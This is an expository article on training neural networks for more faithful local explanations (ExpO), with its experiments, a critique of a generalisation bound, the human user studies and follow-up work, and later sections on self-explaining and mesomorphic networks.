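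The one-dimensional penalty takes less compute than the full one, but it can't detect everything that the full one can. Suppose a model's output is the product of two features, $f(x) = x_1x_2$. If either feature stays fixed, the output is a linear function of the other, so the one-dimensional penalty is zero everywhere. But when both features vary, the output contains the product of the two changes, which no linear function can match. The full penalty is then $\sigma^4$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

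More generally, let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives and suppose that it stays constant over the neighbourhood. With many neighbours, the two penalties approach

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{full}} = \frac{\sigma^4}{2}\sum_{j,k} H_{jk}^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{1D}} = \frac{\sigma^4}{2d}\sum_{j} H_{jj}^2$$

The one-dimensional penalty includes only the diagonal entries, which describe how the output curves along each feature separately. The other entries describe interactions between features, as in a lending model where extra income matters more to applicants with little debt. The explanation would give a wrong forecast to an applicant who changes both income and debt, and the one-dimensional penalty does nothing to prevent this error.

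### Results on regression data

Plumb and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training on seven regression datasets. The smallest describes 392 cars, and the largest, MSD, is used to predict the release years of 515,345 songs. The models were fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 units. For each dataset, the researchers searched over these sizes for the network that predicted best on validation data without any penalty, then reused its architecture for the penalised models.

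A suitable value of $\gamma$ depends on the scales of the two losses, which vary with the data and the network. Plumb and colleagues therefore choose a relative weight, which is the ratio of the weighted penalty to the prediction loss on a single batch at the start of training. With a relative weight of 0.1, if the prediction loss on that batch is 1.0 and the unweighted penalty is 0.02, then $\gamma$ is 5. $\gamma$ then stays fixed, so the ratio changes as the two losses change.

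They tried six relative weights between 0.001 and 0.1 and kept whichever predicted best on the validation data, without considering explanation quality. The results therefore show how much the explanations improve when accuracy comes first. A user willing to accept a less accurate model could probably improve them more.

The table gives test-set averages over 20 trials. MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. Because the targets had variance one, always predicting their average would give an MSE of about 1. The last three columns give the neighbourhood fidelity of LIME's explanations, where lower is better.

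| Dataset | Features | MSE, no penalty | MSE, full | MSE, 1D | Fidelity, no penalty | Fidelity, full | Fidelity, 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autompgs | 7 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| communities | 102 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| day | 14 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.0058 | 0.0012 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 |
| housing | 11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
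| music | 69 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| winequality-red | 11 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 |
| MSD | 90 | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.548 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 |

The full penalty reduced LIME's error on every dataset, by 28% on communities and by more than 90% on day and winequality-red. Plumb and colleagues also measured point fidelity and stability, and repeated all three measurements with MAPLE on every dataset except MSD, where MAPLE was too slow. They describe the gains as often over 50% and at least around 25%, but a few are slightly smaller. For example, MAPLE's point fidelity on the music data went from 0.17 to 0.14, an 18% reduction.

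MAPLE is the more demanding test because its learned neighbourhoods may not resemble the random ones used in training. MAPLE's neighbourhood error on the housing data fell from 0.066 to 0.033.

Plumb and colleagues report lower error with the full penalty on the communities, day and MSD datasets, and similar error on the other four. The penalised models had a small advantage because they received an extra round of tuning over six weights, so it is safer to conclude that the penalty did not reduce accuracy on these datasets than that it improved it.

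The one-dimensional version usually improved the explanations less, and on two datasets it predicted noticeably worse. On communities, the error rose from 0.49 to 0.55. On day, it rose from 0.001 to 0.0058, and the instability of MAPLE's explanations increased several thousandfold from practically zero. Both figures for day are still tiny in absolute terms because the relationship in the data is almost exactly linear, and even with an error of 0.0058 the model explains over 99% of the variance.

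For the day results, Plumb and colleagues report a mean of 0.0058 and a figure of 0.0088, which they label a standard error. The 0.0088 is presumably the standard deviation across the 20 trials, because the standard error of a quantity that is never negative cannot exceed its mean. A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a few runs went very badly.

Averages also hide differences between inputs. Plumb and colleagues show LIME's explanations for individual houses. For one randomly chosen house, the one-dimensional penalty reduced the error from 1.15 to 0.02 and the number of coefficients that were non-zero after rounding from 11 to 7. That house was an extreme case, because the average error without a penalty was only 0.14. The paper used the full penalty for five other houses, and the error fell by a factor of 8 to 75 for three of them, by about a quarter for the fourth, and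 not at all for the fifth.

The penalised housing model also used the features differently from the original. In LIME's explanations, the coefficient for the share of residents classed as lower status roughly doubled, while the coefficients for taxes and two measures of location roughly halved. The two models predict about equally well, but the better explanation describes the penalised model, so someone who wanted to understand the original would learn little from it.

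### Hospital deaths, and ordinary weight penalties

SUPPORT2, the only medical dataset, has 9,104 patients with 51 features each, and the task is to predict death in hospital. Over ten trials, accuracy was 83.0% with no penalty, 83.4% with the full penalty and 82.0% with the one-dimensional version. Plumb and colleagues explained the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For the positive class, the error of LIME's explanations fell from 0.182 to 0.051 with the full penalty and to 0.085 with the one-dimensional version. The error of MAPLE's explanations fell from 0.035 to 0.018 and 0.025, respectively. Because a straight line in the logit is a curve in the probability, these explanations would follow a patient's predicted risk less closely than they follow the logit.

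Many training procedures already penalise the network's weights, either by their absolute values ($l_1$) or by their squares ($l_2$). Both penalties should make a network simpler in some sense, so they are a natural comparison. On five of the six datasets Plumb and colleagues tried, neither made much difference to the explanations. On the housing data, $l_1$ reduced the neighbourhood error of LIME from 0.14 to 0.13 and $l_2$ reduced it to 0.12, while the full ExpO penalty reduced it to 0.057. On winequality-red, $l_2$ increased the error from 0.033 to 0.047.

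The day dataset was again the exception: both weight penalties cut LIME's error by more than 80% and also improved the predictions. When the true relationship is a straight line, almost anything that discourages needless complexity brings the network closer to it. On the other datasets, networks with smaller weights evidently still had many bends.

### Why a steep function can be easy to explain

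The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output changes between any two inputs. Limiting it is a common way to make a model smoother, but this differs from ExpO's penalty. The straight line $f(x) = 100x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 100 and a fidelity error of zero. The ripple $f(x) = 0.1\sin(20x)$ from the first section has a Lipschitz constant of only 2, yet a line fitted to it at $\sigma = 0.5$ explains none of its behaviour. A limit of 10 on the Lipschitz constant would rule out $100x$ and allow the ripple, even though $100x$ has the lower fidelity penalty.

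For the loan applicant, a model that adds 0.2 to the score for every extra £1,000 of income is just as easy to describe as one that adds 0.02. Steepness does not make an explanation wrong, though it may cause other problems, such as making the score more sensitive to errors in the data.

The important part of the model is the remainder after subtracting the fitted line. In a 2019 workshop version of the paper, Plumb and colleagues made the strong claim that an upper limit on this remainder's fidelity error, Lipschitz constant or total variation (roughly, the total distance it moves up and down) also limits the other two.

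The claim is only partly true. If the remainder has a small Lipschitz constant, its error over the neighbourhood must be small, but a small error does not imply a small Lipschitz constant. For example, the function $0.001\sin(100{,}000x)$ has a mean squared error of only 0.0000005 around a flat line, yet its slope swings between −100 and 100. The 2020 version says only that the quantities are related.

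The difference matters for explanations based on gradients. A network could keep ExpO's penalty low even if its output had many tiny, sharp ripples. These would hardly affect LIME's fitted line, but the input gradient, and any saliency map made from it, could change completely between two almost identical inputs.

### Does the improvement carry over to new inputs?

Training applies the penalty around the training points, but most people who ask for an explanation will be new cases. The workshop version by Plumb and colleagues includes a mathematical argument that the benefit carries over. Let $r(f, x)$ be the neighbourhood fidelity of the best line at $x$. Write $R_{\text{train}}$ for its average over the $n$ training points and $R_{\text{new}}$ for its expected value at a new input. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training points, the proposition states that

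$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{train}} + C(\sigma)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $C(\sigma)$ is an upper limit on the variance of the model's output within any neighbourhood. The last term is a margin that shrinks as $n$ grows.

The proof first shows that $r$ always lies between 0 and $C(\sigma)$. The best constant has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the output over the neighbourhood, and the best line with a constant term can't do worse. The proof then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent, bounded quantities is likely to lie from its expected value. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C(\sigma) = 1$, the margin is 0.039.

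The second step fails for a trained model. Hoeffding's inequality requires a function $f$ that was fixed before the points were drawn, but training used these points to fit $f$, partly by making $r(f, x_i)$ small at them. The values of $r$ at these points therefore tend to be lower than at new points.

As a counterexample, suppose there are 1,000 training points and so many features that the points' neighbourhoods barely overlap and cover almost none of the space where new inputs fall. A flexible enough network could be almost linear in all 1,000 neighbourhoods and far from linear elsewhere, with an error of 0.5 at a typical new input. The average error on the training points would be about zero, so the proposition would put the expected error at no more than about 0.04, when it is really 0.5.

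The standard fix is to use a bound that holds for every function the training could have chosen. For a choice among $K$ functions, this replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(K/\delta)$. Choosing among six finished models would widen the margin by about a quarter, but training chooses among all possible settings of the network's parameters. Even the smallest network in the search for the housing data has 1,301 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, the margin for 506 houses grows to more than five times $C(\sigma)$. The error can never exceed $C(\sigma)$, so this bound is uninformative.

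*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in explainers such as MAPLE, which fit their local surrogates to a finite sample and can therefore overfit it. Two of the paper's four authors, Plumb and Talwalkar, also worked on ExpO. Its measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, swaps the roles of the real data point and its neighbour. It draws a point $x'$ near a real data point $x$ and checks how well the surrogate made for $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$. The surrogate is therefore always tested on realistic inputs, whereas random noise often produces combinations of features that never occur, where a model's behaviour can be erratic and of little interest.

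Their bound on the error at new points has the same form as the 2019 one, but the margin is the product of two factors. One measures the complexity of the local surrogates and is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ data points. The other, the disjointedness factor, is 1 when all the neighbourhoods coincide and $\sqrt{n}$ when none of them overlap. With no overlap, the product stays roughly constant as $n$ grows, so more data do not reduce the margin, as in the counterexample above. Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, but a simple surrogate fits them less well. On several standard regression datasets, Li and colleagues found that the disjointedness factor could grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ without a large increase in the surrogates' error.

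This bound covers an explainer fitted to the sample, not a model trained on it, so it doesn't establish the 2019 proposition. The table above is better evidence because its figures come from test points. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to those points, provided that nobody used them to train or select the model. The improvement showed up on held-out data, so networks probably don't behave like the counterexample on datasets of this kind.

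### Objections and later tests

Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Plumb and colleagues questioned the method's novelty, while the fourth counted its novelty as a strength. One of the three observed that the algorithm computes the residual of a linear fit and could be written on a single line. Another pointed to earlier work by Qin and colleagues, who had penalised departures from local linearity to protect networks against adversarial attacks (small changes to an input, designed to cause errors). Plumb and colleagues replied that the novelty lay in the connection to explanations. They argued that theirs was the only method that was differentiable, worked with any model and needed no expert knowledge.

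They also described the witness method as more complex and less efficient. For linear witnesses the difference is smaller than this suggests, because the gap in the symmetric game is the same quantity as ExpO's penalty and gives the predictor the same gradient. ExpO adds random neighbours, which make the idea usable on any table of numerical features. The meta-review of Plumb and colleagues' paper praised the experiments, but its biggest concern was lack of novelty.

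The objection about dimension is more serious in practice. One reviewer argued that ExpO is unusable for inputs with many features, where people most need explanations, because its computation grows with the cube of the number of features. The authors replied that the computation for the one-dimensional version does not depend on the number of features, and that it had worked on datasets with about 100. Images have far more. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the full version would need over 3,000 neighbours for each photograph and some 29 billion operations to fit each line. The one-dimensional version would avoid both requirements, but it would check only one of the 3,072 values at each step and miss every interaction between pixels.

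Training time was already a problem on tabular data when other researchers used the method. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) applied both ExpO penalties to logistic regressions and small neural networks on seven classification datasets, adding the penalty only for the last 20 of 100 passes through the data. On Adult, a census dataset, training a network took 1,580 seconds with the full penalty, 686 with the one-dimensional version and 82 with the paper's own penalty. On a dataset of news headlines, the one-dimensional version was slower than the full one, at 852 seconds against 762.

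Two reviewers made a more basic complaint, that the experiments evaluate the method on what it optimises. One of them found it "not very surprising" that penalising fidelity error lowers it. The authors replied that the scores came from points to which the penalty had never been applied, and that stability also improved although the penalty included only fidelity. They also cited their user study on the housing data as a more direct test of usefulness.

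The first answer rules out memorisation but doesn't address the complaint, since the measure is still the one that training targeted. The second is weaker than it looks. LIME's instability fell by 74% or more on all seven regression datasets, but that should be expected, because reducing a smooth model's curvature improves both measures.

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023) uses two measures that do not involve fitted lines, so they provide a more independent test. The insertion score is the model's average confidence in the class as pixels are added to a blank image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. The deletion score is the average confidence as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order. If the explanation is good, confidence rises quickly during insertion and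 falls quickly during deletion.

Yoshikawa and Iwata compared their own method, which trains directly for these scores, with a version of ExpO-Fidelity adapted to images. The adapted version divides each image into 64 square patches, hides random sets of them instead of adding noise to pixels, and penalises the error of LIME's linear fit to the results. On two image datasets and six tabular ones, the fidelity penalty did not effectively improve either score. For 1,000 test images explained with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients inside the network, both scores improved in 38.7% of cases with the fidelity penalty, 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 57.8% with Yoshikawa and Iwata's method.

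Their own method has an advantage on these scores because it was trained for them, as ExpO was for fidelity. But they also measured sensitivity-n, which none of the methods trained for. This test hides random groups of features and checks whether the sum of their attributions tracks the fall in the model's confidence. The fidelity penalty did not consistently improve this score either. This result should count against any broad claim that ExpO makes explanations more faithful. The test is not entirely fair to ExpO, though, because Grad-CAM does not fit lines and Plumb and colleagues did not design the fidelity penalty for images.

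*Improving Decision Sparsity* tested whether the explanations became simpler, as the housing examples suggested. It counted how many features must change to the values of a typical negative case before a positive prediction becomes negative. For neural networks on Adult, this number was 1.27 with and without the full penalty. With the penalty, it fell from 1.35 to 1.28 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and from 1.69 to 1.52 on a diabetes dataset. Training directly to reduce the number brought it to between 1.00 and 1.07 on all three datasets.

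These small changes make sense, since a line with many non-zero coefficients can fit a model's outputs as well as a line with few. Test accuracy stayed within three percentage points of ordinary training on these three datasets. On the diabetes data, however, the network's AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.60, a much larger loss than any in the original experiments. Neither later paper reported neighbourhood fidelity, so neither replicates ExpO's main result, though both test how far its benefits extend.

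## A test of whether people can use the explanations

Fidelity and stability scores compare an explanation with a model and don't measure whether people can use the explanation, so Plumb and colleagues also ran a study with people, using the housing data from their regression experiments. Participants had to change the features of a house to bring a model's predicted price up into a target range, with a local explanation to guide them. The loan applicant from the first section faces the same kind of problem.

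### The task

The screen showed two panels, Condition A and Condition B, which started from the same house. One panel used an ordinary network, and the other used a network trained with ExpO's fidelity penalty. Each panel listed the house's features, with a number for how much changing each one was expected to affect the price. The participant changed one feature at a time by a fixed amount, seeing the new price and a new explanation after each change, until the price was in the target range. The main measure was the number of changes this took.

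Starting both panels from the same house matters because some houses are harder to explain than others. But it also lets a participant solve one panel and use what they learned on the other. Plumb and colleagues therefore randomised which model appeared as Condition A for each participant. This stops the carry-over from consistently favouring one model, but does not remove it.

They also replaced the feature names with labels such as "Item 7", so that participants could not rely on knowing what makes houses expensive. The numbers had no plus or minus signs. Pressing "+" always moved the feature in the direction that should raise the price according to the explanation, so participants did not have to work out that they should lower a feature with a negative coefficient. Each person played only five recorded rounds, to limit how much they could learn about the models themselves, such as that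 the number for Item 7 was usually wrong. The number of steps did not change substantially between the first round and the last.

### Results

Sixty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each completed five rounds in each of two conditions, for a total of 600 rounds. Most rounds took between 5 and 20 steps, but a few took hundreds, which Plumb and colleagues attributed to random clicking. They removed every participant who had a round in the top 1% by number of steps, using a cut-off of 150, and kept 54 people.

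| | Ordinary model | ExpO model | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach the target | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Participants who found its explanations more useful | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Participants who said it better matched their expectations | 11 | 26 | 17 |

Participants needed 30% fewer steps with the ExpO model (p = 0.001, t-test). For the two ratings, Plumb and colleagues report p-values of 0.012 and 0.042 from chi-squared tests. These values match a test of whether the 54 answers were split equally among the three options, which is not quite a test of whether participants preferred one model to the other. Excluding participants with no preference and comparing 28 with 11 and 26 with 11 gives p-values of about 0.01 and 0.02, so the conclusion holds, but only about half of all participants favoured the ExpO model on each question.

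Most participants who preferred it mentioned how well the predicted changes matched the actual ones. One wrote that it "seemed to do what I expected more often". Another complained that the ordinary model's predictions "seemed completely unrelated to how the price actually changed". Most participants who preferred the ordinary model cared about finishing quickly, and one said that it made the task easier. Plumb and colleagues suggest that these participants got lucky, because a model that behaves unpredictably will sometimes jump straight into the target range.

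### The simulated participant

Human participants learn, guess and get bored, so Plumb and colleagues also gave the task to a simple algorithm. If the model's current prediction is $y$, the target is $t$ and the explanation gives feature $i$ the coefficient $c_i$, the algorithm scores that feature as

$$s_i = -\lambda\,\Big|\,|c_i| - |y - t|\,\Big|$$

and picks it with probability $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The best score goes to the feature whose expected effect is closest to the remaining gap. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and three features have coefficients of size 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 5$, the algorithm picks them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With $\lambda = 0$, each has a probability of one third, and as $\lambda$ grows the algorithm almost always picks the first.

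The algorithm needs randomness because one that always takes the best-looking option can get stuck in a loop. Plumb and colleagues tried a range of values for $\lambda$ and report that the algorithm, like the human participants, did better with the ExpO model.

Some of the excluded participants may have been carefully following a bad explanation rather than clicking at random, since these loops could also produce a round of several hundred steps. If such rounds occurred mostly with the ordinary model, removing them made ExpO's advantage look smaller than it was. Plumb and colleagues do not report how many of the excluded rounds came from each model.

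The algorithm has no memory and no built-in information about houses, so its result cannot come from learning, prior knowledge or carry-over between panels. Its only information about the house comes from the explanation. Some researchers now use language models as simulated users, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that these models can bypass the explanation they are supposed to be testing.

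### What else could account for the difference

The two panels differed in the model as well as in the quality of the explanation, and some models' predictions are easier to change than others'. Plumb and colleagues printed explanations of both kinds of model for five houses. The largest coefficient for each house was between 0.31 and 0.36 for the ordinary model, and between 0.43 and 0.47 for the penalised one. Someone who always pressed the button with the largest effect would have moved the penalised model's price 31% to 52% further per step, even if both explanations had been perfect. Participants needed 43% more steps with the ordinary model, which is within that range.

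This may be a coincidence. The penalised model's other coefficients were smaller on average, and reaching a target range sometimes takes only a small move. But the study can't rule out that coefficient size explains ExpO's advantage, and the simulated participant doesn't settle the question because it used the same two models. The most informative setting would be $\lambda = 0$, where the algorithm ignores the size of the coefficients and any advantage for ExpO must have another source. Plumb and colleagues do not discuss the result at that setting. Even there, the signs of the coefficients presumably still decided which way each feature moved.

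A cleaner experiment would keep the model fixed and vary the explanation, for example by shuffling the numbers among the features for half of the participants.

Plumb and colleagues also didn't include a plain linear model, whose explanation is exact everywhere and never changes. It would probably have done at least as well as ExpO on this task, because participants only had to move the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was any good. A linear model with arbitrary coefficients would be just as easy to steer. The reason to prefer ExpO to a linear model is therefore its accuracy, which the study didn't test. One of the paper's four NeurIPS reviewers asked for a comparison with other interpretability methods in the user study, and called the existing result unsurprising.

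The result is unsurprising because the task rewards the same property that the penalty enforces. Each step checks whether a linear forecast holds a short distance away, which is close to the definition of neighbourhood fidelity. The simulated participant strengthens this objection, since an algorithm that understands nothing can also benefit from the better explanations. But researchers propose changing a decision as one of the main uses of local explanations, so it is reasonable to test it directly. The result is good evidence that people can act on more accurate coefficients, but weak evidence that they understand the model better.

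Another reviewer would have liked the researchers to preregister their hypotheses and analysis by publishing them before collecting data. This matters most for the exclusion rule, which Plumb and colleagues present as a response to the very long rounds in their data. The simulated participant needs no such rule, which is somewhat reassuring, though the researchers still had to choose which values of $\lambda$ to try.

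They conclude that fidelity and stability are good proxies for interpretability, even after a model has been trained to optimise them. They tested only one pair of models on one dataset, which is not much support for such a general claim.

### Does a more accurate explanation help people more?

A preregistered experiment with 200 people did keep the model fixed. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed participants wandering curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and similar bumps elsewhere did not affect it. The researchers positioned a heat map to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

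They were right 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, the drop from 85% to 70% was significant, and the last step made no meaningful difference. Accurate explanations therefore helped, but making a poor explanation slightly better did not. Even with perfect heat maps, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern that the AI used.

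Overlap with a known region is a different measure from neighbourhood fidelity, so these percentages can't be converted into ExpO's scores. But if fidelity has a similar threshold, halving LIME's error could help people a lot or not at all, depending on how large the error was to begin with. The findings of *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) are more discouraging. Across 3,735 instances of people working with AI, common explanation metrics did not align with the outcomes of human decisions.

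### Predicting a model's output

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 335 people on three tabular datasets with five features each. The explanations came from LIME or from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. One group saw signed attributions, which show whether each feature pushes towards or against the prediction. Another saw importance scores, which left out the features that pushed against the prediction. A third group saw no explanations.

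| Correct predictions of the AI's output | Adult Income | Forest Cover | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation at any point | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Importance scores shown | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed attributions shown | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Signed attributions in training, hidden in the test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |

Signed attributions produced large gains, but interviews with 20 other participants suggest that people achieved them by adding the bars on each side and choosing the side with the larger total. Everyone interviewed who saw signed attributions ended up doing this, and it requires no knowledge of how the model uses the features. When the researchers hid the attributions, about two thirds of the gain remained on the income data, but only about a quarter on the wine data and none on the forest data.

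ExpO's participants also saw a new explanation at every step, so their success may have depended on reading the numbers in the same way. They did not have to deal with signs, because the "+" button accounted for the direction.

Predicting the effect of a change may be harder. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this by giving a language model SHAP values for a forecasting model and asking it to predict whether the output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to the three most influential features. It was right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% with a written explanation added, but the difference was not significant. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and always answering "rise" would score 46.7%. This is weaker evidence than the human studies because a language model is only a rough substitute for a person.

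### Changing a model's output

The recent task closest to ExpO's is in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), in which 340 people tried to reverse a neural network's classification by changing a single feature. Some participants learned from the weights of a linear surrogate and others from a decision tree. On the wine data, participants succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with trees. On the mushroom data, there was no significant difference. Seeing the weights did not significantly improve forward predictions on either dataset.

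The 43.6% success rate is not directly comparable with ExpO's results, where all the recorded rounds ended at the target, because ExpO's participants could keep trying and got a new explanation after each change. Another difference is that *Rules or Weights?* used one global surrogate for the entire dataset. The surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, but when the researchers simulated users with a cognitive model, changes that went well past the surrogate's threshold succeeded more often. The researchers inferred that the surrogate and the network switched classes at quite different points. A surrogate can therefore classify most cases correctly and still be a poor guide to how far to move a feature. A local fidelity penalty should reduce this kind of error.

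However, more detailed numbers do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked people to act as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had rejected for internships, and to choose courses that would get each student accepted as soon as possible. In an experiment with 100 participants, some explanations only ranked the three most important skills, while others also showed how much each skill mattered. The extra information did not significantly improve decisions. The algorithm was a logistic regression, so inaccurate local explanations were not the reason.

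Participants in that study preferred the more detailed explanations even though they performed no better with them. This is a reason to give the ratings in ExpO's study less weight than the step counts.

ExpO's study also assumed that every change was equally practical, which is far from true in credit decisions. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined how often SHAP and LIME explanations highlight features that a rejected applicant could change to gain approval. In one example, 32.3% of SHAP explanations highlighted the share of available credit in use, but changing it could lead to approval in only 10.7% of those cases. In another, 48.1% highlighted monthly income, and in some cases the applicant would have had to earn less to be approved. An ExpO penalty could make the coefficient for income more accurate, but it would not show whether the applicant could change their income or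 whether doing so would be enough for approval.

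## Networks that output their own local coefficients

LIME and MAPLE compute their coefficients separately from the prediction, so the two can be inconsistent. Some networks avoid this by outputting a coefficient for each feature of the input and using the weighted sum of the features as the prediction. For the loan applicant, these coefficients would be the ones used to compute the score of 0.44. They could still predict the effect of extra income badly, because changing the income also changes the coefficients.

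### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model and let its coefficients depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$$

A deep network computes coefficients $\theta(x)$ for each input $x$, and the model's output is $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$. Without further constraints, this model is almost as flexible as any other deep network and no easier to interpret. The general version replaces the raw features with a small set of concepts $h(x)$, such as the strokes in a handwritten digit, so that $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x)$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call these models self-explaining neural networks, or SENNs.

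The coefficients of an ordinary linear model are also its slopes, which is why they can forecast the effect of a change. SENN's penalty is meant to restore this property. If $\theta$ were constant, the chain rule would give the model the gradient $\theta^\top J_h(x)$, where $J_h(x)$ holds the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the inputs. The penalty is the distance between the actual gradient and this ideal:

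$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \rVert$$

Training adds it to the prediction loss with a weight $\lambda$. With raw features, $J_h$ is the identity matrix, so the penalty is simply the distance between the weights and the input gradient. The product rule shows where a difference comes from:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \theta_i(x) + \sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial \theta_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

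Changing feature $i$ affects the output directly, through its own weight, and indirectly, by altering all the weights. The penalty is the size of the indirect effect. Suppose there is one feature and the network sets $\theta(x) = x$, so that $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the weight is 3 but the slope is 6, so using the weight to predict the effect of a small change in $x$ gives half the true change. The penalty there is the difference between the slope and the weight, which is 3.

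A zero penalty means that the weights equal the slopes, but both can still change quickly. For example, $f(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ can be written with the weights $x_1/f$ and $x_2/f$. The weighted sum of the inputs is $f$ and the weights equal its gradient, so the penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin, where there is no gradient. Yet the weights change from (1, 0) at the point (0.1, 0) to (0, 1) at the point (0, 0.1).

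Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave the intercept out of their formulas. If the network also outputs an intercept that depends on the input, the penalty becomes even weaker. The parabola can then have the weight $2x$ and the intercept $-x^2$, since $2x \cdot x - x^2 = x^2$. The weight equals the slope, so the penalty is zero, but the function is still a parabola. The same construction works for any smooth function, so with a free intercept the penalty makes the explanation a correct tangent without making the model any more linear.

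In the experiments, the penalty made the weights steadier. On the COMPAS and breast cancer datasets, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy as $\lambda$ varied, although the penalty often improved accuracy too. SENN's weights were consistently more stable than explanations from LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell slightly, from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% at the largest $\lambda$. On COMPAS, SENN reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression.

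Their test of whether the weights reflect true importance is less convincing. They remove a feature from SENN by setting its weight to zero, then check whether the predicted probability drops more for larger weights. But in a model that adds up its terms, removing one always lowers the sum by exactly that term, so weights could pass this test even if they were far from the model's slopes.

### Perfect predictions from false weights

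*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that several later networks kept SENN's structure but dropped its gradient penalty. It lists many other constraints. For example, attention weights have to be non-negative and add up to one, while other designs penalise the weights' absolute values or limit how many features can have a weight. These constraints restrict the size or number of the weights but do not tie them to the model's slopes.

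Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a deep network to output the weights and intercept of a linear model for each input, with one set per class in classification. Feature $m$ then contributes $w_m x_m$ to the prediction. They put an $l_1$ penalty on the weights. "Mesomorphic", a chemistry term for an intermediate phase of matter, here means both deep and locally linear.

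On 35 classification datasets, Kadra and colleagues found that the mesomorphic network's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary network of the same type or that of CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. Producing an explanation takes a single pass through the mesomorphic network. For the Adult census data this took 0.02 seconds, while SHAP took 565 seconds to explain the ordinary network.

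Kadra and colleagues also say that the network "intrinsically learns to generate similar linear hyperplanes for neighboring data instances", so it would need no penalty to enforce this. Their evidence comes from a toy problem with two classes shaped like half-moons. They used the weights generated for each point to classify its nearest neighbours from both classes. The weights classified 84% of neighbours correctly when they used 10 neighbours and 77% when they used 200. But a linear model can classify most neighbours correctly and still have the wrong slopes.

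*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how a network can predict correctly with misleading weights. The true function is $x_1 + 3x_2$, so the true effects are 1 and 3 everywhere. At the point (2, 4), its value is 14. A network that outputs the weights (7, 0) there also predicts 14, because $7 \times 2 = 14$. The network can predict perfectly wherever $x_1$ isn't zero by setting $w_1 = (x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1$ and $w_2 = 0$, even though these weights imply that $x_2$, the more important feature, has no effect.

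Hammer and colleagues argue that the $l_1$ penalty encourages such degenerate weights. This is right in general but not for the weights in their example, as the table shows.

| Weights at (2, 4) | Prediction | l1 penalty | Distance from true slopes | Forecast for (3, 4), true value 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), the true effects | 14 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| (7, 0) | 14 | 7 | 6.7 | 21 |
| (0, 3.5) | 14 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 14 |

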